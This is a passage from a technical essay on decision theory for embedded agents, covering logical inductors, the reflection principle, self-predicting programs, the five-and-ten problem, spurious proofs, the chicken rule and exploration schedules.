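up to an error that vanishes as n grows. For example, suppose φₙ costs 30 cents today, but the market sees a 20% chance that it will later cost 96 cents, and otherwise expects a low price. Let p be 0.95 and δ be 0.005, so w is 1 if the price reaches 96 cents and 0 otherwise. At least 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 cents, of today's price must then come from the case where the later price is high. Dividing by 0.2 gives a conditional price of at least 0.95. The division is informative only if Eₙ(w) does not itself shrink to zero, because the error could then be larger than the quantity we divide by.

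An exact threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be the sentence "The price of φₙ on day 2ⁿ will be below 0.5". If that price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false by definition, so today's price for φₙ, conditional on the later price being at least 0.5, should be about zero. A theorem with an exact threshold would require this conditional price to be at least 0.5.

The continuous version holds in this example. With p = 0.5, the weight is positive only when the later price is above 0.5, where φₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is zero. The right side is almost zero too, because the later price will be so close to 0.5 that the weight is almost zero. With p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005, the weight is 1 for every later price near 0.5, whether above or below it. Today's conditional price is then about 0.5, which is more than 0.49, as the theorem requires.

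### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar requirement in philosophy, called Reflection. If you suppose that you will later give a claim probability r, your present probability for it, on that supposition, should also be r. *Reflections on Reflection* (1994) calls the principle counterintuitive and reports that van Fraassen first supported it with a Dutch book of bets made at different times.

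Suppose your probability of rain is 0.3, conditional on your probability tomorrow being 0.8. A bookmaker buys a bet from you for 30 cents that pays $1 if it rains and is cancelled if your probability tomorrow is not 0.8. If it is 0.8, the bookmaker sells the bet back to you for 80 cents. The bookmaker also makes a small side bet that your probability will not be 0.8, and so profits either way. Traders in a logical inductor's market use the same idea.

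The main counterexamples to Reflection concern people who have reason to distrust their later selves. Van Fraassen (1995), which defends Reflection without Dutch books, recounts that most of his critics' examples resemble Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Another counterexample, which *Reflection and Disagreement* takes from the philosopher William Talbott, involves forgetting. Joe is confident that he had sushi for breakfast, but he expects to have forgotten this in a year. He is reasonable, yet he violates Reflection. One response is to limit the principle to cases where people don't expect to lose information. Spohn (2023) keeps van Fraassen's principle and pairs it with a backward-looking one.

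Joe's problem does not carry over directly to a logical inductor, because the deductive process never removes a sentence it has proved, but a version of Ulysses' problem does. We could set every price on day 2¹⁰ (day 1,024) to zero and still have a logical inductor. It would then be a mistake on day 10 to trust that later day's prices. The self-trust theorem allows for this because it constrains prices only in the long run.

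*Deference done better* raises a different difficulty. Some experts are not certain that they deserve to be trusted, and the most popular principles modelled on Reflection become inconsistent when applied to them. The paper proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. Self-trust is also an inequality about decisions if we rearrange it as

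Eₙ((φₙ − p) × w) ≥ 0

Suppose someone offers shares of φₙ at price p, and a buyer takes w shares, where w depends on the later price. The inequality means that, by the market's estimate, the buyer's expected profit is at least zero, up to the vanishing error.

Trusting one's later decisions takes more than trusting one's later beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They prove, under strong assumptions, that certain agents have this trust. One assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They see logical induction as a starting point for a more realistic result, since it can handle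 beliefs about beliefs, but they consider it insufficient, partly because its early prices can be almost anything.

### Programs that act on predictions of themselves

If an agent is a deterministic program, logic also determines what it does on day n, so a logical inductor can price the sentence "The agent goes left on day n". The agent can look up this price before it acts. In 2020, Garrabrant showed the consequences with a series of short programs that each choose between left and right every day. L denotes the price on day n of the sentence "The program goes left on day n".

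**Doing the opposite.** The simplest program goes left on day n if L, the price of "The program goes left on day n", is below 1/2, and goes right otherwise. That sentence is then true exactly when its own price is below 1/2, just like the paradoxical sentence, so L converges to 1/2. The program contains no coin flips, but no efficient observer can predict its moves better than by guessing. Its moves can include much longer runs of left than coin flips would, but the share of days on which it goes left keeps returning to 1/2, even within any subset of days that is easy to compute.

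If the program compares L with 0.3 instead of 1/2, L converges to 0.3, and the program goes left about 30% of the time, in an unpredictable pattern. A deterministic program can use this method wherever it would otherwise flip a biased coin.

Now suppose that going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The program compares the market's price for winning given each action and takes the action with the higher price. It should go left, but the market may price winning at about 50 cents given right and about zero given left. The program then always goes right, so it never produces the evidence that would correct the price given left.

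We can give a program that tries to win two rules that take priority over winning. If L, the price of going left, is below 0.01, the program goes left, and if the price of going right is below 0.01, it goes right. L can't stay below 0.01, because the program would then go left every day and traders would buy. The program therefore keeps trying left, and traders can profit if the market underprices winning given left. Once that price is accurate, the program goes left unless L is above 0.99. It ends up going left about 99% of the time.

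**Copying the winner.** Another program keeps the two exceptions, but replaces the comparison with a different question: supposing that it won, what did it probably do? It then goes left with the probability that the market gives to left on that supposition. If the program goes left with probability q, it wins by going left with probability q and by going right with probability (1 − q)/2, so

P(left | win) = q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q/(1 + q)

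The market is predicting what the program will do on the same day, after it has applied the formula, so q has to equal 2q/(1 + q). Only q = 0 and q = 1 satisfy this. Starting from q = 1/2, repeated use of the formula gives 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9, but these aren't the program's probabilities of going left on successive days. The exceptions rule out values near 0, because a program with q = 0.01 would copy a probability of about 0.02, and the price would be too low. This program also ends up going left about 99% of the time.

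### Predictions that make themselves true

The reverse of the simplest program goes left if L is above 1/2, and right otherwise. Like the machine that outputs the oracle's answer about itself, it makes either prediction correct, so no trader can profit whether L stays close to 1 or close to 0. Even if going left pays $10 and going right pays $5, a logical inductor can keep predicting that the program will go right and never be wrong.

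The same thing can happen to an agent that does try to maximise its payoff. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or green button, has its memory erased, and then chooses again. It knows which of the two choices it is facing. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it evaluates each choice separately and assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q), so red is better if q is above 2/3. An agent that expects to press red will therefore do so, and its expectation will be correct.

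Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, always puts things off, so he predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues for starting instead with the "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. When a program's prediction brings about its action, the happy and unhappy predictions can be equally accurate, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy.

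### Choosing the best consistent prediction

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, is a proposal by Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Demski and others that makes this choice part of the theory. The agent starts with a function f instead of a fixed set of probabilities, where f(p) gives the probabilities it thinks would be correct if it adopted the probabilities p. It must adopt some p with f(p) = p, so that it still considers its probabilities correct once it has adopted them. Among these fixed points, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

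In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any level of confidence is then accurate. Under FixDT, Bob should be certain of success, assuming he would rather not fall.

The function f has to be continuous to guarantee a fixed point. For the sentence "My probability is below 0.5", f must therefore fall steeply near 0.5 instead of jumping from 1 to 0.

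FixDT also doesn't need a separate list of actions. Suppose we wire a robot's motor to turn on with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to its turning on. Every probability is then a fixed point, and the robot controls the motor by choosing one. Garrabrant's cooperative oracles also select a good fixed point, but the oracle makes the selection rather than the agent.

The main objection is that the agent may be unable to learn what it controls. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its motor. Under the true one, the motor turns on with the probability p that the agent predicts, and under the false one, with probability p/2. The average is 0.75p, whose only fixed point is 0, so the agent predicts that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses imply this outcome, so neither gains weight, and the agent never learns that it could have turned the motor on.

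Learning can also push the agent away from a fixed point. Suppose that when the agent assigns probability p to the motor turning on, the true probability is f(p) = 2p − 0.5 for p between 0.25 and 0.75, with f(p) = 0 below this range and f(p) = 1 above it. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent's probability is 0.52, the motor turns on 54% of the time, which favours hypotheses that move the probability further from 0.5. The fixed point at 0.5 is therefore repulsive, while 0 and 1 are attractive. An agent that adjusts its beliefs to what it observes can find the attractive fixed points, but these may be bad for it.

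For example, suppose a news network forecasts bank runs, and its forecasts make depositors nervous enough to cause 5% more runs than it predicts. If it forecasts 100 runs, there are 105, and if it then forecasts 105, there are about 110, so each honest correction leads to more runs. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, but viewers who noticed would adjust them back up, and the numbers would no longer be honest probabilities. With a robot, we could instead build the motor to bias its response towards better outcomes. But the motor would then need a way to tell which outcomes are better, and it would be making the decision that FixDT was supposed to make.

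Some readers of the proposal consider these objections less serious. One argued that attractive fixed points are enough, and sketched how an agent could use them to learn what it controls. Suppose the agent watches two switches, one that follows its predictions and one that behaves like a fair coin. If it predicts that both will usually be up, and only the first usually is, it has evidence that it controls the first. Another reader pointed out that every learner stays ignorant about some things it never tries. For example, you will never find out whether doing a handstand with a burning banknote between your toes would bring about utopia. The comparison is partly fair, but the robot's untested option is turning on its own motor, which is a much more ordinary action to want to know about.

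## What would happen if the agent did what it never does

An agent that follows evidential decision theory needs a conditional probability for every option, including the ones it will turn down. A logical inductor's guarantees do not reach these probabilities, for three reasons that build on one another:

1. The probability of an outcome given an action is a ratio, with the probability of the action as its denominator.
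2. An agent that predicts itself well learns which actions it doesn't take. If it takes $5 over $10 every day, the price of "The agent takes the $10 today" falls towards zero.
3. The theorems allow prices to be wrong by an error that vanishes over time, but at no particular rate. The error can therefore remain as large as the price of an untaken action.

Suppose the price of "The agent takes the $10" is 0.001, and the price of "The agent takes the $10 and gets $10" may be off by 0.001. The two prices should be equal, because taking the $10 always pays $10. But the second could be anything from 0 to 0.001, so the probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10, could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent took the $10 half the time, the same error would change this probability by at most 0.002.

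The error changes the agent's overall forecast of its payoff by at most one cent, but it can determine which bill the agent takes.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the earlier example of the five-and-ten problem, a designer gave the agent a wrong model of what its actions cause. An agent that works out the consequences for itself can make the same mistake.

The wiki article *5-and-10* describes two informal ways this can happen. In one, the agent supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger amount, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10. In the other, the agent is certain it will never take the $5. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "If I take the $5, I get a million dollars" is true. The agent then takes the $5 to get the million.

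People also have strange expectations about things they would never do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking someone who is about to take the $10 what would happen if they took the $5. The person might answer that they would have to be blind. This answer does no harm, because the $5 still looks worse. But a formal agent can be about to take the $5 while making absurd predictions about the $10.

A little uncertainty about its own behaviour does not solve the agent's problem. Any real agent's hardware may fail, so no action has a probability of exactly zero, but an action's results during a hardware failure are a poor guide to its normal results. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, worth $5, and would take the right path, worth $10, only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If the damage would cost it $100, the right path is worth −$90 conditional on the agent taking it, however rare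 cosmic rays are, so the agent keeps going left.

Its conditional probabilities are accurate, because for this agent going right is a sign of damage. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, supposing that it takes the better action, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. But going right doesn't cause the damage, and is a sign of it only because of the agent's own reasoning.

### A proof that makes itself true

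Agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities can make this mistake too. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent and a universe that are simple programs and can refer to each other's code through quining. The agent can take $5 or $10, and the universe pays it the amount it takes. The agent searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y", where x and y can be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

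An agent that searches for long enough will find such a proof, even though there seems to be no reason for one to exist. Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which implies that if the axioms prove "If S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S.

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because $5 is more than $0.
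2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, as an "if … then" statement whose first part is false.
4. S is therefore true if it is provable. The axioms can prove this by following the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem they prove S.

A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers agents that stop searching after a fixed time. Thinking for longer does not help the agent, because S is true. Proofs like this one are called spurious because they prove what an action leads to only by using the fact that the agent doesn't take it.

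This agent is biased, because it takes the $10 only if it fails to find a certain kind of proof. It could instead look for any proof about what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. In this simple universe, it would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If we rewrite the universe so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to predict, the honest proof gets longer, while the spurious one can skip the complicated part.

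An agent that accepts proofs from others is also at risk. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an online post, credits Benya Fallenstein with first noticing the problem for updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it made any observations. The agent in the post takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action is best. A malicious program can make it choose badly by supplying a spurious proof in which the agent will find no error.

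### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that blocks spurious proofs. Before the agent considers what its actions lead to, it looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

The agent never has to carry out this threat, as long as its axioms prove only true statements. If it found a proof that it won't take the $10, it would take the $10, and the axioms would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent can't use one to prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe.

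*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) showed that some agents need something like this. The agents in the paper have an oracle that tells them whether a sentence is provable. For each action, an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose the agent checks $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would record $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5, and so would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

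Now suppose the agent checks the highest possible payoff first for both bills. If there were a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would record the highest payoff for the $10 and take it, contradicting the proof. This search order works just like the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that it is the only order that guarantees the best action for all possible payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen nevertheless calls the rule "not wholly satisfactory", because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The obvious version for probabilities, taking any action that has probability zero, may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

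The rule can also mislead the agent. Suppose the universe pays $10 for taking the $10, unless the axioms prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. No such proof exists, so taking the $10 would pay $10. But an agent that reasons with these axioms and follows a search order like the one above can prove that it takes the $10 only if such a proof exists. It concludes that taking the $10 would pay nothing, so it takes the $5. As with the cosmic ray, the agent judges the better action by the strange circumstances in which it would take it.

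The rule also protects an agent only when it evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein consider using a similar search to judge a program that always outputs Low, although Medium has a higher payoff and High has the highest. One can prove that the program doesn't output Medium, so one can also prove any statement about what would follow if it did, including that it would get the highest payoff. The search may therefore pick Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex something has to be before we can sensibly ask what it should have chosen, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count.

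From the outside, the right answer seems obvious because we can replace the program with one that outputs High and see what happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we can do this only after dividing the world into an agent and everything else, which they consider most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world can't observe how its payoff depends on its action, because it only ever sees the action it takes.

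### A trader that no outcome can refute

A logical inductor can learn an action's consequences without proving them, but only if the agent sometimes takes that action. In the previous section, a program always went right because the market's price gave it almost no chance of winning if it went left. Garrabrant uses the five-and-ten problem to show how a market can keep such a price forever.

In his example, the agent gets a utility of 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. Each day, it looks up the market's expected utility conditional on each action. It takes the $5 if that value is higher for the $5, and the $10 otherwise. The market is a logical inductor much like the standard one, except that one trader starts with most of the money.

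This trader buys and sells conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out to be false. A trader can build them from ordinary shares. Suppose "The agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents and "The agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs 1 cent. The trader sells one share of the second sentence and uses the money to buy half a share of the first. There are three possible results:

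- If the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false, and the trader gains and loses nothing.
- If the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, the trader owes $1 and receives 50 cents, so it loses 50 cents.
- If the agent takes the $10 and doesn't get $10, the trader receives 50 cents and owes nothing.

The trader has in effect bet at even odds that the $10 won't pay, conditional on the agent taking it. With enough money, the trader can use such bets to push the conditional price arbitrarily low.

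Each day, the wealthy trader uses all its money to keep the expected utility near 0.5 conditional on taking the $5, and near zero conditional on taking the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 turn out to be accurate, and its bets about the $10 lapse because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing, so it can do the same the next day.

Other traders may correctly bet, against the wealthy trader, that taking the $10 would pay $10. But their bets lapse too, so they never earn the money needed to move the price. No trader exploits the market, so it meets the logical induction criterion even though the agent takes the $5 every day.

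The example assumes that the deductive process settles each day's action and payoff by the next day, so that the trader gets its money back in time to trade again. If settling takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on days far enough apart, and the agent then takes the wrong bill on those days.

Garrabrant showed only that some logical inductors do this. A reader asked whether a trader with most of the money was representative of the underlying difficulty. Another replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but said that whether they do is a difficult question.

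The first reader also suggested adding traders who would keep the price of every action above some minimum. This would make the conditional probabilities well defined, but it would not make the wealthy trader lose money. That trader can lose only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

### Giving proved statements probability 1

Another reply in the discussion offers a repair that works in Garrabrant's example. The market assigns probability 1 to everything the deductive process has proved, and its prices each day must follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent's utility is by definition a tenth of the amount it takes, so the process can quickly prove "If the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1".

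The market must then give probability zero to the agent taking the $10 and getting less than $10. If "The agent takes the $10" costs 0.001, then "The agent takes the $10 and its utility is 1" must also cost 0.001, so the conditional probability that its utility is 1, given that it takes the $10, is 1. The wealthy trader can no longer lower that probability, however much it bets.

But the repair works only if the agent can prove what taking the $10 would pay before it has to choose. The reply notes that logical induction is meant for problems where the agent doesn't have time to do this and must generalise from experience instead. If the payoff depended on a slow program, for example, there might be no proof to constrain the wealthy trader. The reply concludes that such problems will probably need new ideas.

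Another reader observed that proof-based agents with a halting oracle do not need the chicken rule, and suggested that the problem might come from the approximation rather than the theory it approximates. But Benson-Tilsen shows that even agents that know exactly what is provable can take the $5 if they check payoffs in the wrong order.

### When conditional prices are reliable

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about conditional prices, called *closure under conditioning*. For any sentence ψ, the prices of all sentences conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the original axioms together with ψ. The conditional prices therefore have all the properties of a logical inductor. For example, the prices of theorems that follow from the enlarged set of axioms approach 1.

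Their definition of a conditional price has to deal with awkward denominators. It is

P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ)

if the top is smaller than the bottom, and 1 otherwise. The market might not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. On day 17, for instance, it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, and without the limit the conditional probability would be 1,200%.

If the price of the condition is exactly zero, the definition gives every sentence a conditional probability of 1, even sentences that contradict each other, because 0 is not smaller than 0. In the five-and-ten problem, this would give taking the $10 the highest possible expected utility, and the agent would take it. The wealthy trader can prevent this by keeping the price of "The agent takes the $10" slightly above zero.

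Conditioning works well if ψ is consistent with the axioms, because the price of ψ then stays above some positive number in the long run. If that number is 0.01, an error of one millionth in the price of "φ and ψ" changes the conditional price by at most one ten-thousandth. The effect on the conditional price shrinks to zero as the errors do.

The theorem also allows the condition to grow. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of sentences, we can condition on the first n of them on day n. If the whole list is consistent with the axioms, the price of the growing condition also stays above some positive number.

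The agent's condition is different because it is replaced each day. On day 50, it conditions on "The agent takes the $10 on day 50", and on day 51 on "The agent takes the $10 on day 51". The theorem does not cover prices that use a new condition each day and drop the old one. The price of the current day's condition can therefore fall towards zero, even if it is positive every day.

Keeping the old conditions would not help. If the agent takes the $5 on day 50, the axioms eventually refute "The agent takes the $10 on day 50". No world is then plausible under the enlarged axioms, which include that sentence, so a trader's possible gains stop growing and no trader can exploit the market. Any prices would therefore meet the definition of a logical inductor, so the conditional prices meet it too.

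The same difficulty arises with questions unrelated to actions, such as what else would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false. On any given day, the market can price other statements conditional on this, but no theorem guarantees that these prices are sensible. The question of what would happen if a deterministic agent took a different action is of the same kind. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic should fail if we suppose that a program outputs something it doesn't, and how this would affect other programs. They are not certain that these questions mean anything.

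### Evidential agents with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles allow the same bad outcome, even though they do not rely on prices that may be slightly wrong. The causal agent described earlier avoided this outcome because it had a separate program for what each action leads to. Suppose an evidential agent has only the program W, which contains the agent and returns the utility it gets. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent has to consider the runs of W in which it takes that action.

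It can do this with a machine E that runs W repeatedly until the agent has taken each bill at least once. E records the utility u(10) from the first run in which the agent took the $10 and u(5) from the first in which it took the $5. E then turns the difference into a probability as the causal agent's machine did. The agent again asks the oracle about E with the threshold 1/2, and takes the $10 if the answer is yes and the $5 if it is no.

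Let the utilities be 0.5 and 1 as before, and let q be the probability that the agent takes the $10. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, E is certain to halt and outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The oracle must then answer yes with certainty, so q is 1, which contradicts the assumption that q is less than 1.

Taking the $10 and taking the $5 are both consistent outcomes. If q is 1, the agent never takes the $5, so E runs forever. The oracle can then answer yes, and the agent takes the $10. If q is 0, the agent never takes the $10, so E again runs forever. The oracle can then answer no, and the agent takes the $5.

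The oracle has the same freedom after any history of probability zero. Suppose a program generates a universe, including the agent's actions and percepts. Another program predicts the next percept by running the first program repeatedly until a run matches the history so far. After a history of probability zero, no run matches, so the oracle can assign any probabilities to the next percept. It might predict that the agent gets a reward after one such history and no reward after another.

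Giving every history a small positive probability removes this freedom, but it doesn't ensure sensible predictions, as the example of the random universe showed. Conditional oracles, a modification of reflective oracles, constrain the answers in a different way.

### Learning from one's own actions

Evidential reasoning can also go wrong when an action has a positive probability. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this with joint AIXI, which uses one Solomonoff mixture for both its actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Wyeth and Hutter present this agent to illustrate what can fail, not as a good design.

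Ordinary AIXI judges its hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. Joint AIXI also judges them by how well they predict its actions. When it considers action a after history h, it gives each hypothesis M a weight proportional to

w(M) × m(ha)

where w(M) is the prior weight and m(ha) is the probability that M gives to the history followed by the action. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

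For example, suppose an agent has two hypotheses, and both imply that taking the $5 pays $5. The first has 99% of the weight, gives a probability of 0.001 to the agent taking the $10, and implies that taking the $10 pays $10. The second has the other 1%, gives the agent an even chance of taking the $10, and implies that taking the $10 pays nothing. If the agent supposes that it takes the $10, the weights become proportional to 0.00099 and 0.005, so the second hypothesis now has about 83%. The expected payoff from taking the $10 is then about $1.65, so the agent takes the $5.

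Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the agent's last action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct percept keeps falling below a fixed number less than 1. Joint AIXI's own actions need not follow any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter treat them as if an adversary had chosen them. But joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, so whether it would fail in practice is an open question.

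Part of the trouble is that the mixture includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by the total fixes this. For example, if the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the other, the probability of the correct one rises to about 0.98. With this change, the mixture learns any deterministic environment that continues forever, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments.

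They also describe a mixture in which hypotheses gain or lose weight only through their predictions of percepts. In the example above, the second hypothesis would keep its weight of 1%, and the $10 would be worth $9.90. This mixture still includes hypotheses in which actions and percepts have a common cause, but their weights depend only on what they imply about percepts given the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because its hypotheses can then describe its own actions. They call it an excellent approach to embeddedness, though one that still assumes unlimited computing power. This agent's hypotheses can also give the probabilities of percepts directly for any action, so it does not have to divide by the action's probability.

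### Should an agent assign probabilities to its own choices?

Some philosophers think that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options while it is deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in the 1970s, and Isaac Levi summarised it as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Before deciding, such an agent could not become nearly certain that it won't take the $10.

One argument for the view treats probabilities as betting odds. Suppose someone offers you a free bet that pays $20 if you take the $5 instead of the $10. You should accept it and take the $5, for a total of $25. Because you can make sure you win, your willingness to bet doesn't show how likely you previously thought you were to take the $5. A second argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own choices are useless, because it should choose the best option however likely it is to do so. Levi also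 argued that if an agent is certain it will choose rationally, it has already ruled out every option but the best ones, so its principles of choice can't rule out any more.

James Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. A bet that changes what you are going to do is a poor measure of what you believed beforehand, but you may still have had a belief. He also argued that beliefs about one's own decisions tend to make themselves true and help cause those decisions. Wlodek Rabinowicz critically examined the arguments in the same year, and Alan Hájek later defended the opposite thesis, that deliberation welcomes prediction.

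Spohn and Levi's view is hard to put into practice for the agents considered here. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, including those about what the agent's program outputs. Leaving out the probabilities of the agent's own actions would also mean leaving out many other estimates. Suppose an agent expects to get $5 if it takes the $5, $10 if it takes the $10, and $5.50 overall. These expectations imply a 10% probability that it takes the $10. To avoid assigning that probability, the agent would have to give up its overall forecast too.

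The view is easier to reconcile with causal decision theory. Joyce argued that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts, and the causal agent with a reflective oracle never uses the probability of its own action. But an evidential agent without such probabilities couldn't calculate the value of the $10 as a ratio. It would have to start with a conditional probability for the $10 paying off, and if that probability were close to zero, the agent would take the $5 and never find out that it was wrong.

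## Exploring on purpose and what it costs

The wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem could misprice the $10 forever because its bets on the $10 always lapsed. The obvious remedy is for the agent to take the $10 now and then even when it looks worse. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, adds two rules to the agent for this purpose, like the ones that made an earlier program keep trying left. Let ε be a small positive number, such as 0.01. Each day, the agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

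1. If the price of "The agent takes the $5 today" is below ε, take the $5.
2. If the price of "The agent takes the $10 today" is below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it.

This is usually called ε-exploration. As in the earlier program, the randomness comes from the market's own prices. While the $5 looks better, the price of "The agent takes the $10 today" settles near ε. The agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

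On those days, the wealthy trader's bet that the $10 pays nothing is settled, and the trader loses money to those who bet the other way. It can't avoid betting on exploration days because it can't tell which days they are, and its fortune is finite, so eventually it can't hold the price down. Once the market values the $10 correctly, the third rule picks the $10, and the agent takes the $5 only when the first rule applies.

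Garrabrant's result is that the lower density of the days on which the agent takes the $5 is at most ε. If ε is 0.01, the share of days so far on which the agent has taken the $5 keeps returning to about 1% or less, though it may be higher in between.

The bound depends on the schedule being unpredictable. If the agent explored every hundredth day, the wealthy trader could choose not to interfere on those days and misprice the $10 on all the others. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that knows it isn't about to explore could treat today as a different kind of case and ignore what it learned from exploring.

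In the discussion after *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant's 2020 talk on programs that predict themselves, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful to need such a rule to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed, but said it seemed to be the best available way to handle false beliefs about actions an agent doesn't take.

### Exploring less and less

With a fixed ε of 0.01, the agent gives up $5 on about 1% of days, or 5 cents a day on average, and this average never falls. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, describes a schedule on which the probability of exploring falls to zero but a malicious trader still runs out of money.

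The probability of exploring must not fall too fast. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the expected number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a rich enough trader can survive that. With a probability of 1/n, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but a trader could misprice the $10 only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of explorations on those days is again 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and those might be the days on which the choice matters most.

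When the market's prices supply the randomness, a second trader can prevent exploration on those days. It keeps the price of "The agent takes the $10 today" slightly above 1/n, so the exploration rule never applies. The shares are so cheap that the trader's total loss stays bounded. Garrabrant points out that this works against any exploration rate that a program can compute quickly, because traders can always choose days far enough apart.

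The solution is to give every efficiently computable infinite set of days X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. The agent explores on day n with probability

Σ p(X) / k(X, n)

where the sum runs over all sets X that contain day n, and k(X, n) is the position of day n within X. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, the agent explores on the k-th power of 2 with probability at least 0.01/k. These probabilities add up to infinity, and the same is true for any other set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. The probability of exploring on day n still falls to zero, because finitely many sets carry almost all of the weight, and the contribution of each one shrinks over time.

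The protection may take a very long time to work. From the weight of 0.01 alone, the expected number of explorations reaches one only after about 10⁴³ powers of 2.

Giving exploration a certain probability also doesn't by itself show that the agent explores infinitely often. The natural proof supposes that exploration stops, and has a trader profit by selling shares of "The agent explores today". *A Difficulty with Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) explains how slow feedback can keep this trader from exploiting the market. Suppose that the agent explores on day n with probability 1/n, and that the trader learns only on day 2n whether it did. If the trader sells one share every day, it takes in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, but its unsettled shares pile up and each might cost it $1, so its possible losses have no limit. If it waits for each sale to settle before making the next, it sells on days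 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and takes in less than $2 in total.

The post's author later marked it as deprecated, because a mild condition removes the problem. The condition is that an efficient program can list infinitely many days, with the result for each day arriving by about the next day on the list. In the example, days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meet this condition. The weighted schedule gives this set its own weight, so the price on the k-th day in the set is at least about p(X)/k, and the patient seller's income grows without limit. Exploration can't stop, because the seller would then exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues' unbiasedness theorem relies on the same kind of timely feedback. Protecting a particular set of days requires the days with timely feedback to lie within that set.

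In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) still require an agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often.

### One trial may be a disaster

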